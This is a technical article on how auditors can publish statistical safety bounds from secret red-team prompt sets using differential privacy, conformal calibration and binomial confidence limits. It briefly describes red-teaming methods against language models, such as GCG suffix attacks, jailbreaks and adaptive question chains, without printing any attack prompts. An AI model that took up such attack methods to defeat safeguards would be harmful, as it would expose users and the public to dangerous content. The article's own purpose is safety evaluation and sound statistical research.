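# Publishing safety bounds from confidential red-team data: differential privacy, conformal calibration and their cost in coverage

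## Secret red-team sets and what a published bound would say

Red teaming means testing an AI model by trying to make it produce harmful outputs. Testers write prompts meant to draw out, for example, weapon-making instructions or a fake news story, and grade the model's responses. A collection of such prompts is a red-team set. AI developers run these sets before they release a model, outside auditors run their own, and regulators have begun to treat the results as their main evidence about a model's safety, as Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

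Auditors often keep their red-team prompts secret, but the public has an interest in the results. Differential privacy adds randomness to a published figure so that it reveals little about any single record behind it. An auditor could combine this with conformal prediction, which uses a batch of scored examples to set a threshold that the next score will stay below with a chosen probability. The auditor could also apply differential privacy to an ordinary confidence limit on how often the model produces harmful output. Either way, the randomness loosens the guarantee, and it can do so by a lot when there are only a few hundred prompts.

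### Grading the outputs

Most red-team studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader counts as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 39 used a trained classifier as the grader, 35 asked a language model to judge, 14 searched the output for refusal phrases and 13 used human annotators, often in combination.

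The same authors then compared different graders on the same outputs. They took 520 harmful requests from a public set, AdvBench, and attacked two open models with GCG, an automated method that appends a machine-optimised string to each request. Of the 520 outputs from one model, Llama-3, one classifier counted 1.9% as harmful, another counted 7.7%, and a human annotator, one of the authors, counted 5.0%. The 7.7% figure was partly error, because that classifier flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The cut-off also affected the results. With one judge's scores on a scale of 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% with a cut-off of 3 and 1.3% when only the top score counted.

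A harmful-output rate has little meaning until the grader and the cut-off are fixed. Here, a grader gives each output a severity score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (worst). The harmful-output rate is the probability that an output scores above a fixed cut-off when its prompt is drawn from a stated source. Any errors the grader makes will also affect a bound on that rate.

### Why holders keep the prompts secret

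The most obvious reason to keep a red-team set secret is that a developer who has the prompts can train the model to refuse them, either deliberately or because the prompts ended up in scraped training data. The next test then measures little more than the model's familiarity with the test. Kaur calls this saturation a structural consequence of public evaluation sets and recommends held-out sets that independent bodies maintain under controlled access.

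Publishing the prompts could also help attackers. A prompt that got past a model's safeguards during a test works as an attack at least until the developer fixes the weakness, and it may work on other models too.

Some of the material is also dangerous. The simulations in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) produced actionable harmful content, including a narrative about synthesising the poison ricin, which the paper prints only in abridged form. This content was in the model's outputs, so an auditor has to guard the responses as well as the prompts. A prompt can also contain hazardous detail if a specialist wrote out most of a procedure to test whether the model would complete it.

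Finally, the people who write the prompts may want anonymity, and deleting their names may not be enough to protect it. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe how Netflix released viewing records without names and outsiders identified subscribers by linking the records to the Internet Movie Database. Prompts could identify their writers in a similar way, since a specialist's prose is probably at least as distinctive as a list of films.

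### The auditor's 300 prompts

A hypothetical auditor holds 300 secret prompts. The auditor runs each prompt through the model once, has every output scored for severity from 0 to 1, and finds 6 outputs above the cut-off of 0.5, an observed rate of 2%.

Kaur discusses a similar real disclosure, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but 4 is the number of prompts, not responses. Readers can't work out from the card how often a single response was harmful, which is what a user of the model would care about. The hypothetical auditor avoids this ambiguity by running each prompt once.

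The auditor could publish either of two statements. One is "the next output scores below s with probability 90%", where s is a conformal threshold read off the ranked scores. The other is "the harmful-output rate is below r with 95% confidence". The first concerns a randomly sampled outcome and the second a fixed parameter of the population, which is the distinction *Private Prediction Sets* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) draws between prediction sets and confidence intervals.

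The percentages are therefore frequencies of different events. Suppose the auditor repeated the whole exercise many times, with 300 fresh prompts each time, and ended each repetition by testing one extra prompt. In at least 90% of repetitions, the output to the extra prompt would stay below the threshold s just computed. The rate bound doesn't involve the extra prompt. In at least 95% of repetitions, the computed r would lie above the true rate, which is fixed.

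For an auditor worried about rare, severe outputs, the threshold is weaker than the rate bound because it allows up to one output in ten to be of any severity. With only 6 of 300 scores above 0.5, a 90% threshold would be no higher than 0.5, and it would be the same whether those six outputs all scored 0.6 or all scored 1.0. The rate bound directly limits how often such outputs occur. How to compute s and r, and how tight they can be with 300 prompts, are ordinary statistical questions that come before any question of privacy.

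The threshold depends on an assumption called exchangeability. *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, that random variables are exchangeable if every reordering leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For the auditor, this means the score after the first 300 could equally well have been drawn first, or 57th. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this condition, which is slightly weaker than independence. If the auditor shuffles a pool of 1,000 prompts, tests 300 and then takes one more from the remaining 700, the 301 scores are exchangeable even though draws without replacement are not independent. The usual rate bounds require the stronger condition of independent draws at a constant rate.

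### Differential privacy

A summary can need protection even if, like these two sentences, it prints no prompts. Dwork and Roth show why with what they call a differencing attack. Suppose the auditor publishes "6 harmful outputs from 300 prompts", later withdraws one prompt, and publishes "5 from 299". Anyone who knows which prompt the auditor withdrew can now tell that the model failed on it, although neither figure reveals this alone.

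Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 paper, set out the definition that most of the field now uses. Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one record, which for the moment means one prompt with its score. The procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

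Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from the randomness inside M. Since D and D′ can swap places, the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and at ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data.

"Differ in one record" has two meanings. In *unbounded differential privacy*, as defined in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, one neighbouring dataset is made from the other by adding or removing one person's data, so their sizes differ. In NIST's *bounded differential privacy*, it is made by changing one person's data, so the sizes match and a procedure may release the size without noise. The bounded definition is the natural choice for the hypothetical auditor, who wants to publish the dataset's size, 300. Under the unbounded definition that size is confidential,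 and the auditor would have to add noise to it or leave it out.

Dwork and colleagues show that a procedure with budget ε under the add-or-remove reading can have a budget as large as 2ε under the replace-one reading, because replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another. Angelopoulos and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both define neighbours as datasets that differ in size, while other authors fix the size.

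### What epsilon limits

A privacy budget ε, such as 1 or 0.1, limits how much a published result can change an observer's belief about whether a particular prompt is in the auditor's set. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds after seeing the result equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities of that result with and without the prompt. Differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε, so it caps the change in the odds. (Under replace-one, the same cap applies to the odds between any two candidates for one place in the set.) *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) considers the worst case, in which the observer already knows every other record. At ε = 0.1, an observer who starts out 50% sure that the prompt is in the set ends up between 48% and 52% sure.

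One can also choose ε by first deciding how much change in an observer's belief is tolerable. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) gives the example of a data agency that accepts at most a doubling of the odds for an observer who starts at even odds. Under the simple cap above, a doubling corresponds to ε = ln 2, about 0.69, and raises a 50% belief to at most 67%.

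The cap covers only what an observer learns because a given record was in the data. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a medical example in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*. A study that ended in 1972 established that smoking causes cancer, so an insurer can now draw unwelcome conclusions about a smoker born later, whose data the study cannot have used. They count this as statistical knowledge, not a breach. For the auditor, the equivalent statistical knowledge is the model's failure rate, which the auditor wants to publish.

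### Laplace noise on a count

To privatise a number, the auditor first needs its sensitivity, the most that one record can change it. Replacing one prompt can turn a harmless output into a harmful one or the reverse, so the count of harmful outputs has sensitivity 1. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* that the choice of neighbours can also affect sensitivity, and therefore the noise. For example, if the auditor published the harmful and harmless counts separately, adding a prompt would change one of them, but replacing a prompt could change both.

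Dwork and colleagues then add a random draw from the Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential whose density at y is proportional to e^(−ε|y|/Δ), where Δ is the sensitivity. This works for the count, where Δ is 1. If the true count is 6, the published value has density at y proportional to e^(−ε|y−6|). If one record changes and the count becomes 7, the density is proportional to e^(−ε|y−7|). The distances |y−6| and |y−7| never differ by more than 1, so the two densities never differ by more than a factor of e^ε.

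| ε | Most the odds can grow | Highest a 50% belief can go | Noise on the count, 95% of the time | As a share of 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% | within ±30 | ±10 points |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 62% | within ±6 | ±2 points |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | within ±3 | ±1 point |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | within ±1.5 | ±0.5 points |
| 5 | 148 times | 99% | within ±0.6 | ±0.2 points |

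With a true count of 6, a privacy budget of ε = 0.1 is too small to be useful, because the noisy count comes out negative about 27% of the time. At ε = 1, the auditor would usually publish a count between 3 and 9. The noise stays the same size as the set grows, so it would be negligible as a share of 30,000 prompts but not of 300.

A threshold is harder to protect than a count. Suppose every score is either 0 or 1, and the threshold is the score at the rank of the last 0. Changing a single 0 to a 1 would then move the threshold from 0 to 1. Its sensitivity is therefore as large as the whole range of scores, and Laplace noise of that size would obscure it, so private thresholds need other methods.

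### A second currency for the budget

Some procedures use bell-shaped Gaussian noise, which does not fit the definition above at any finite ε. Far enough out in the tail of the curve, the ratio of the two densities exceeds any fixed factor. A common repair adds a small term δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Kazan and colleagues warn that δ is not quite the probability that the ε guarantee fails, although authors often describe it that way. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0000001, they can prove only that the 50% belief stays between 48% and 52% with probability at least 99%, well short of 1 − δ. As an extreme example of what δ permits, a procedure that prints each prompt in full with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the inequality even at ε = 0. With 300 prompts, this procedure would leak one prompt on average at δ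 = 1/300, and at δ = 0.00001 the chance of any leak is about 0.3%.

Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proposed a simpler measure for such noise, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). It is based on the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the published result under D and under D′. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbours and every α > 1, the Rényi divergence of order α between the two output distributions (a standard measure of how much they differ) is at most ρα. Roughly, large privacy losses are then no more likely than they would be for a Gaussian variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on a quantity of sensitivity Δ gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). For the auditor's count, ρ = 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.2, and ρ = 1 to about 0.7.

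To compare ρ with ε one needs a conversion. Bun and Steinke show that the privacy loss exceeds ρ + λ with probability at most e^(−λ²/4ρ). Setting that probability equal to δ and solving for λ gives

ε = ρ + 2·√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

At δ = 0.00001, ρ = 0.1 converts to an ε of about 2.2 and ρ = 1 to about 7.8. The second guarantee looks weak, since e^7.8 is more than 2,000.

However, the conversion is worst-case and loses tightness in both directions. A procedure with a pure budget of ε satisfies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2, so ε = 1 becomes ρ = 0.5. Converting that ρ back at the same δ gives ε = 5.3, although the procedure's pure budget is still 1. An auditor choosing between Laplace and Gaussian noise would do better to compare the noise itself and the beliefs it permits than the converted budgets.

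## What 300 prompts can support before any privacy noise

Even without privacy noise, a set of 300 prompts limits how tight the auditor's two statements can be, especially for rare, severe outputs.

### Ranking the scores

The auditor can compute the threshold s by split conformal prediction, which sets the threshold using examples that were not used to train the model. These examples form the calibration set. The auditor's model and grader are already fixed, so all 300 scores can go into the calibration set. If the auditor had used 100 of the prompts to adjust the grader, only the scores from the other 200 could go in.

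The auditor picks α, the tolerated chance that the next score exceeds the threshold, here 0.1. The auditor then sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the score at position

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 300 and α = 0.1, the product is 270.9, so s is the 271st score and 29 scores lie above it.

This works because, if the scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, the score of a new, untested prompt is equally likely to land in any of the 301 positions when sorted with the other 300. It is at or below s exactly when it lands in one of the first 271, which has probability 271/301, or 90.03%. In general, the coverage is k/(n + 1). Rounding up adds less than one position, so the coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or between 90% and 90.33% for the auditor. Position 270, the plain 90th percentile of the 300 scores, would give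 only 89.7% coverage.

The argument does not depend on the distribution of the scores or the quality of the grader. Ties can only raise the coverage, provided the published statement reads "at or below s" and not "below s". This wording matters if the grader gives every refusal a 0, because those scores are all tied.

The smallest α that gives an informative threshold is 1/(n + 1), about 0.33% for 300 prompts, and the threshold is then the highest score in the set. At α = 0.001 the formula gives position 301, but there are only 300 calibration scores. The only valid threshold is then 1, the top of the severity scale, which no output can exceed anyway. An informative threshold that only one output in a thousand exceeds requires at least 999 prompts.

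### Average and realised coverage

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the auditor might have drawn. Each set gives its own threshold, and as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out, each threshold has its own coverage over an infinite number of new examples. The auditor publishes only one threshold, so readers of the audit depend on the coverage of that threshold, called its realised coverage.

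If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the exact distribution of the realised coverage is known. Let F(x) be the probability that a new score is at or below x, so that the realised coverage is F(s). Applying F to the 300 scores keeps their order and turns them into independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, so F(s) is the 271st smallest of 300 such draws. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) uses this step to prove that the realised coverage follows a Beta distribution, one of a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1. Its parameters are k and n + 1 − k, which for the auditor gives Beta(271, 30).

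The mean of Beta(271, 30) is 271/301, the same 90% as before, and its standard deviation is about 1.7 percentage points. In nine calibration sets out of ten, the realised coverage lies between about 87.0% and 92.7%. It is below 90% in 47% of sets. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual conformal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the distribution's lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage.

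Adding prompts narrows the spread of realised coverage only slowly. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many prompts. The book also proves that ties do no harm here either, since they can only raise the realised coverage.

An outsider checking the threshold, such as a regulator, would see still more variation. If the regulator ran 100 fresh prompts from the same source, the expected number of outputs at or below s would be 90, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, because the regulator's sampling error adds to the auditor's. A count of 85 would be no evidence that the auditor had made a mistake.

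### A rank that holds with 95% confidence

An auditor who wants 95% confidence that the realised coverage is at least 90% can publish a score from a higher position. To find that position, let q be the score that exactly 90% of outputs stay at or below. The score at position k has realised coverage under 90% only if it is below q, which requires at least k of the 300 scores to be below q. Each score is below q with probability 0.9, so the chance of failure is the probability that a binomial count with 300 trials and success rate 0.9 is at least k.

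This chance is the 47% above at position 271, 7.0% at position 278 and 4.6% at position 279, so the auditor should publish the 279th score. The binomial condition goes back to Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) turns it into a rule for small samples that takes the desired coverage and confidence and returns the position. It also includes a version for a limited number of future cases, like the regulator's 100 prompts.

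To get this confidence, the auditor has to move the threshold up eight positions, from the 271st score to the 279th. Average coverage rises to 279/301, or 92.7%, so the auditor is in effect running the ordinary method with α at 7.3% instead of 10%. The size of the increase in the threshold itself depends on the gaps between the scores. In the auditor's data, both the 271st and 279th scores are at or below 0.5.

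Requiring confidence also lowers the highest coverage that 300 prompts can support. A threshold set at the highest score in the set has average coverage of 99.67%, but with 95% confidence its realised coverage is at least 99.0%.

### Bounding the rate directly

The rate bound r starts from the count of harmful outputs, 6 of 300. The Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, compares every possible harmful-output rate with that count. If the true rate were 5%, then 300 independent prompts would produce six or fewer harmful outputs only 0.7% of the time, so 5% looks too high. If the true rate were 3%, they would do so 20% of the time, so the auditor can't rule out 3%. The bound is the rate at which this probability equals 5%, the solution of

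Σ C(300, j) · r^j · (1 − r)^(300 − j) = 0.05, summing over j = 0 to 6,

where C(300, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts out of 300. The solution is r = 3.9%, almost twice the observed rate of 2%.

The method works because the bound falls below the true rate only when the count is unusually low. For any true rate, the counts low enough to cause this have a combined probability of at most 5%. Because counts are whole numbers, this probability is usually somewhat less than 5%, which makes the bound slightly cautious.

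With no harmful outputs, the equation reduces to (1 − r)^300 = 0.05, and r is about 1.0%. A test on 300 prompts therefore can't support a bound below about 1%. To support a bound of 0.1%, the auditor would need 2,995 prompts without a single harmful output.

With 300 prompts, the exact binomial distribution gives the auditor a 95% bound of 3.9%. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of quantities between 0 and 1, also gives a valid 95% bound, but it adds about 7.1 points to the observed rate whatever that rate is, so the auditor's bound would be 9.1%. An auditor who wanted to bound the average severity, rather than the rate above a cut-off, could not use the exact binomial method and would need Hoeffding's inequality or one of its refinements.

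### How the threshold and the rate bound are related

The threshold with 95% confidence and the rate bound come from the same equation. The auditor chose position 279, which leaves 21 scores above the threshold, because if 10% of outputs exceeded a fixed score, the probability that 21 or fewer of 300 would exceed it is under 5%. The threshold calculation fixes the rate at 10% and solves for the count, while Clopper and Pearson solve for the rate given the count. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) accordingly writes the confidence of a conformal threshold as a cumulative binomial probability.

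The 279th-lowest score is at or below 0.5 exactly when no more than 21 of the 300 scores exceed 0.5, which is also exactly when the rate bound for a cut-off of 0.5 is 10% or less. A reader can therefore use the 279th score to check the rate bound, and vice versa.

| Scores above the threshold, of 300 | Position of the threshold | Average coverage | Coverage with 95% confidence | Rate bound for the same count |
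|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 99.7% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 298 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 294 | 97.7% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| 21 | 279 | 92.7% | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| 29 | 271 | 90.0% | 87.0% | 13.0% |

If the auditor fixed a severity cut-off with an agreed meaning before looking at the scores, the rate bound is the better statement for one model and one grader, provided the prompts are independent draws. Hand-written red-team prompts may not be. A conformal threshold is the right tool when the cut-off has to be chosen from the data. The auditor must then fix the threshold's position in advance, because the coverage figures don't hold if the position is picked to match a convenient gap in the scores.

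A similar problem arises if the auditor tests several versions of a system on the same prompts and reports only the best. With five versions, one simple remedy is to compute each bound at 99% confidence, so that the five chances of error add up to at most 5%. For a version with 6 harmful outputs, this raises the bound from 3.9% to 4.8%.

### When the data also tune a filter

Suppose the developer adds a classifier that gives each output a suspicion score and blocks outputs that score too high. The developer wants to use the 300 prompts to decide how strict this filter should be. A conformal threshold on severity doesn't answer this, because the developer needs to limit the harm that gets past the filter.

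Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the conformal method to problems of this kind. The user defines a loss for each example, between 0 and some maximum B, which must never increase as the setting becomes stricter. In the filter's case, the loss could be 1 if a harmful output gets through and 0 otherwise. The method picks the loosest setting λ at which

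(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on example i. The expected loss on the next example is then at most α.

The proof resembles the rank argument. If the developer also knew the next example's loss at every setting, they could choose the loosest setting at which all 301 losses average at most α. By exchangeability, the next example is equally likely to be any of the 301, so its expected loss at that setting would be at most α. The actual rule replaces the unknown loss with B, the worst possible value, so it never picks a looser setting. Since a stricter setting never increases the loss, the expected loss under the actual rule is also at most α. When the loss is 1 for a score above λ and 0 otherwise, the rule allows 29 scores above the threshold at α = 0.1 and returns position 271, as split conformal prediction does.

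For a target of 1%, the losses on the 300 prompts can add up to at most 2.01, so the filter can let through at most two of the six harmful outputs. The developer could also use the severity score itself as the loss, in which case an output scored 0.6 would add less to the total than one scored 1.0.

The 1% is again an average over calibration sets. If the developer fixes the allowance of two harmful outputs in advance, the binomial calculation still applies, and the rate at which harmful outputs get through is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. *Conformal Risk Control* gives an example of how much results vary between calibration sets. It uses 1,000 images to tune a system that marks tumours in medical images, so that the system would miss 10% of tumour pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

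The condition that a stricter setting never increases the loss is easy to break. For example, the developer might prefer to limit the share of harmful outputs among those that pass the filter. Tightening the filter can raise this share if it removes mostly harmless outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a non-monotone loss for which their method misses its target by almost the whole range of the loss.

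With enough data the damage is limited. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, proved that when the user chooses among m settings, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most

B·√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2·√(2n·ln(2m))).

With 300 prompts, 100 settings and losses between 0 and 1, the excess is 10.3 points, so a target of 10% guarantees no better than 20.3%. Lowering the target enough to guarantee 10% is impossible because it would have to be negative. With 10 settings, the excess is still 8.2 points.

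*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a more useful result for systems that answer only when confident, by measuring how stable the chosen confidence threshold is. K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when any one example is removed. With 300 examples and a 10% error target, the guarantee loosens by about 0.6 percentage points for each place the threshold moves, using the average value of K. The user can estimate that average by resampling the data. It should be small if the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, and the same would be true of a filter's suspicion score.

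### Bounds computed for language models

Several groups have computed bounds like these for language models, without privacy protection. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, studied the simplest case, a single fixed prompt. They sampled outputs and computed two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the probability that an output is harmful. A two-sided interval splits the 5% error between its ends, so its upper end is higher than the one-sided bound. For the auditor's 6 of 300, the two-sided interval is 0.7% to 4.3%.

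Their sampling budget was only 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per setting. They saw no harmful outputs when they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 a question about explosives. The upper limit was 26.4% in most settings, which corresponds to about 12 outputs by the formula for a clean test. The upper limits for a similar prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, ranged from 3.8% to 5.2%. The lower limits were always zero.

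Nazeri and colleagues got lower limits above zero by searching the model's possible outputs instead of sampling them. Their algorithm uses the model's internal activations to pick partial outputs that look likely to turn harmful, extends them, and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful outputs it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability, so this lower bound carries no 5% risk of error. But the bounds are tiny. For a question to Llama about robbing a bank, one setting gave a lower bound of about 1.3 in a million, while the Clopper–Pearson upper limit was 10%. The search proves that the model can produce such an output, but it doesn't lower the upper limit, which a safety claim depends on. It also requires access to the model's probabilities and activations, which an outside auditor may not have.

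Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, bounded how often conversations drawn from a large space produce a catastrophic response. They took 68 scenarios about chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime from HarmBench, a public test set, and built a pool of 100 related questions for each. They drew random sequences of questions from each pool in four ways. One method drew questions at random, sometimes adding a jailbreak, which is text meant to defeat the model's safeguards. Two followed chains of similar questions, and the last adapted to the model's refusals. For each scenario and method, they sampled 50 conversations, had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether any response was catastrophic, and computed a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval.

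The models, now superseded, differed widely. For DeepSeek-R1 in the cybercrime scenarios, random questions with jailbreaks gave a median interval of 72.1% to 93.5%. In the chemical and biological scenarios, the median interval for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.1% to 10.6% under all four methods. That interval corresponds to 1 catastrophic conversation in 50. The observed rate of 2% is the same as in the auditor's 6 in 300, but the smaller sample raises the upper limit from 4.3% to 10.6%.

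Each interval applies only to conversations drawn by the stated method, not to those a real attacker would choose. Each model has 272 intervals, and at 95% confidence up to about 14 of them could be expected to miss the true rate. The medians that summarise these intervals have no 95% guarantee of their own. The large differences between models are still convincing, but a regulator should be careful about relying on any single interval.

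Conformal methods are more useful when the bound should differ from prompt to prompt. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, studied how many times a user could run a prompt before the model gave an unsafe response. They trained a model to predict this number, then used a calibration set to correct the predictions so that for 90% of new prompts the first unsafe response would come no earlier than predicted. Many prompts produce nothing unsafe within any practical number of runs, so before running each prompt, they used its content to set the probability that it would get a full set of runs. They then gave more weight to prompts that had been less likely to get one.

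The experiment used 99,442 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset, and about 30 million responses from a small Llama model. An automatic classifier labelled a response toxic if it scored above 0.5. Over five runs, coverage stayed close to the 90% target at every sampling budget tested. A version that ignored the prompts when allocating the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

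This success depended on a calibration set of nearly 20,000 prompts. The method's theorem guarantees coverage of 90% minus a margin, which at 95% confidence is at least 3.2 points for a set of that size. For 300 prompts the margin is at least 26 points, so the guaranteed coverage would be at most 64%. Actual coverage would probably be higher, but the auditor could not publish it as guaranteed. Davidov and colleagues warn that the 90% is an average over all prompts. A developer can't assume that it holds for only the prompts with the longest predicted safe runs.

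Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studied systems that may decline to answer. The tasks were extracting names and data fields, answering factual questions and classifying text, so the errors were ordinary mistakes, not harmful outputs. Kotte looked for a confidence threshold above which the model's average error would be at most α. Kotte uses the name conformal risk control for a guarantee that holds with 90% confidence, which is stronger than the original method's guarantee on expected loss.

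If a model's average error μ is above the target α, it must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its inputs, regardless of sample size and even with a perfect confidence score. A 72-billion-parameter model with a 24% error on one name-extraction task would have to decline at least 15.6% of inputs to reach 10%. For the auditor's model, a perfect filter would need to block only about 1% of outputs to cut the harmful-output rate from 2% to 1%.

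Certification was still rare. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and strict target, and certified 51 with Hoeffding's inequality, 72 with a bound that accounts for the variance, and 80 with a method based on sequential betting. None of the certified systems exceeded its target on test data from the same source as the calibration data. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another, 14 of 16 systems exceeded their targets.

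Certification was even rarer when only a tenth of the data, at most a few hundred examples, was used for calibration. Hoeffding's inequality then certified 1.1% of combinations and the betting method 4.2%. Much of this rarity comes from the choice of bound. With 300 answers and no errors, Kotte's version of Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 7.1% on the error rate, while the Clopper–Pearson bound at the same 90% confidence is 0.8%. The exact Clopper–Pearson method is the better choice when every outcome is either harmful or harmless, as with the auditor's fixed cut-off.

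## Choosing a private threshold with the exponential mechanism

Replacing one prompt can move the 271st score too far for Laplace noise to be useful, but ranks are much more stable. If the auditor replaces one prompt, the number of scores below any fixed value, such as 0.37, changes by at most 1.

The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007, uses this stability. The auditor lists candidate thresholds before looking at the scores, gives each a penalty based on its rank, then draws one at random, favouring low penalties, and publishes it. In *Private Prediction Sets*, Angelopoulos and colleagues used this mechanism to build a private version of split conformal prediction and proved that coverage is at least the target for any distribution of scores.

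### Drawing a threshold at random

The auditor first divides the severity scale into m bins and rounds each score up to the upper edge of its bin. These upper edges are the candidate thresholds. With 100 equal bins, they are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.

Let q be the target level, meaning the share of scores that should lie at or below the threshold. The penalty for edge eⱼ is

wⱼ = max( (number of scores below eⱼ)/q, (number of scores above eⱼ)/(1 − q) ).

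The first term is large when the edge is too high and has many scores below it, and the second is large when the edge is too low and has many scores above it. At q = 0.9, each extra score below the edge adds 1.1 to the first term, while each extra score above it adds 10 to the second. This heavier penalty for low edges suits a safety claim, because a threshold that is too low breaks the coverage guarantee, while one that is too high is only less informative.

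In its standard form, the mechanism publishes edge eⱼ with probability proportional to

e^(−ε·wⱼ/(2Δ)),

where Δ is the sensitivity of the penalty. Replacing one record changes each penalty by at most Δ, so it changes each weight by at most a factor of e^(ε/2). The sum of the weights, which turns them into probabilities, also changes by at most e^(ε/2). Each probability therefore changes by at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires.

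### Raising the target level

The random draw can land below the intended rank, so the auditor has to aim higher than rank 271. For a tolerated miss rate α, Angelopoulos and colleagues set the target level to

q = (n + 1)(1 − α)/(n(1 − γα)) + (2/(εn))·ln(m/(γα)),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the auditor picks without looking at the scores. If γ were 0 in the first term, that term would be the ordinary conformal rank divided by n. The second term allows for the number of places by which the draw might fall short. The draw can fall short by more than this with probability at most γα, and the division by 1 − γα makes up for those cases.

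The allowance comes from bounding the chance of drawing an edge with a much larger penalty than the best one. An edge whose penalty exceeds the best one by at least tΔ has at most e^(−εt/2) times the best edge's weight. There are at most m such edges, so the chance of drawing any of them is at most m·e^(−εt/2). This bound equals γα when t = (2/ε)·ln(m/(γα)). For any target above one half, each score above an edge adds Δ to the penalty, so t is also a number of places in the ranking.

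With m = 100, γ = 0.1, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the allowance t is 18.4 places. The first term of the formula corresponds to rank 273.6, and adding t puts the target at about rank 292. With probability at least 99%, at least 274 of the 300 scores lie at or below the published edge. The 274th score covers the next output with probability 274/301, or 91.0%. Even if the threshold covered nothing in the remaining 1% of draws, coverage would be 0.99 × 91.0%, or 90.1%.

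Privacy at ε = 1 therefore moves the target up by about 21 places, and the random draw accounts for 18 of them. Tuning γ hardly helps, since even the best value, about 0.07, gives a target of 291.9. Using 10 bins instead of 100 lowers the target to 287.5, but the threshold can then take only ten values.

As printed, the coverage theorem applies only to α between 0.5 and 1. This must be a mistake, because the proof needs a target level of at least one half and the experiments use α = 0.1.

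### A missing division

Replacing one prompt changes the number of scores below an edge by at most 1, and the number above it by at most 1. The sensitivity Δ is therefore the larger of 1/q and 1/(1 − q), which is about 38 at the auditor's target level of q = 0.974.

Both the 2021 and 2022 versions of *Private Prediction Sets* print the weights as e^(−ε·wⱼ/2), without dividing by Δ. Wu and colleagues, who adapt the same algorithm, divide by Δ and prove that the result is ε-differentially private. For the printed weights, the standard argument gives a privacy budget of ε·Δ, or roughly ε/(1 − q). An auditor who chose ε = 1 would therefore have a guarantee of about 38, which is too weak to offer meaningful protection.

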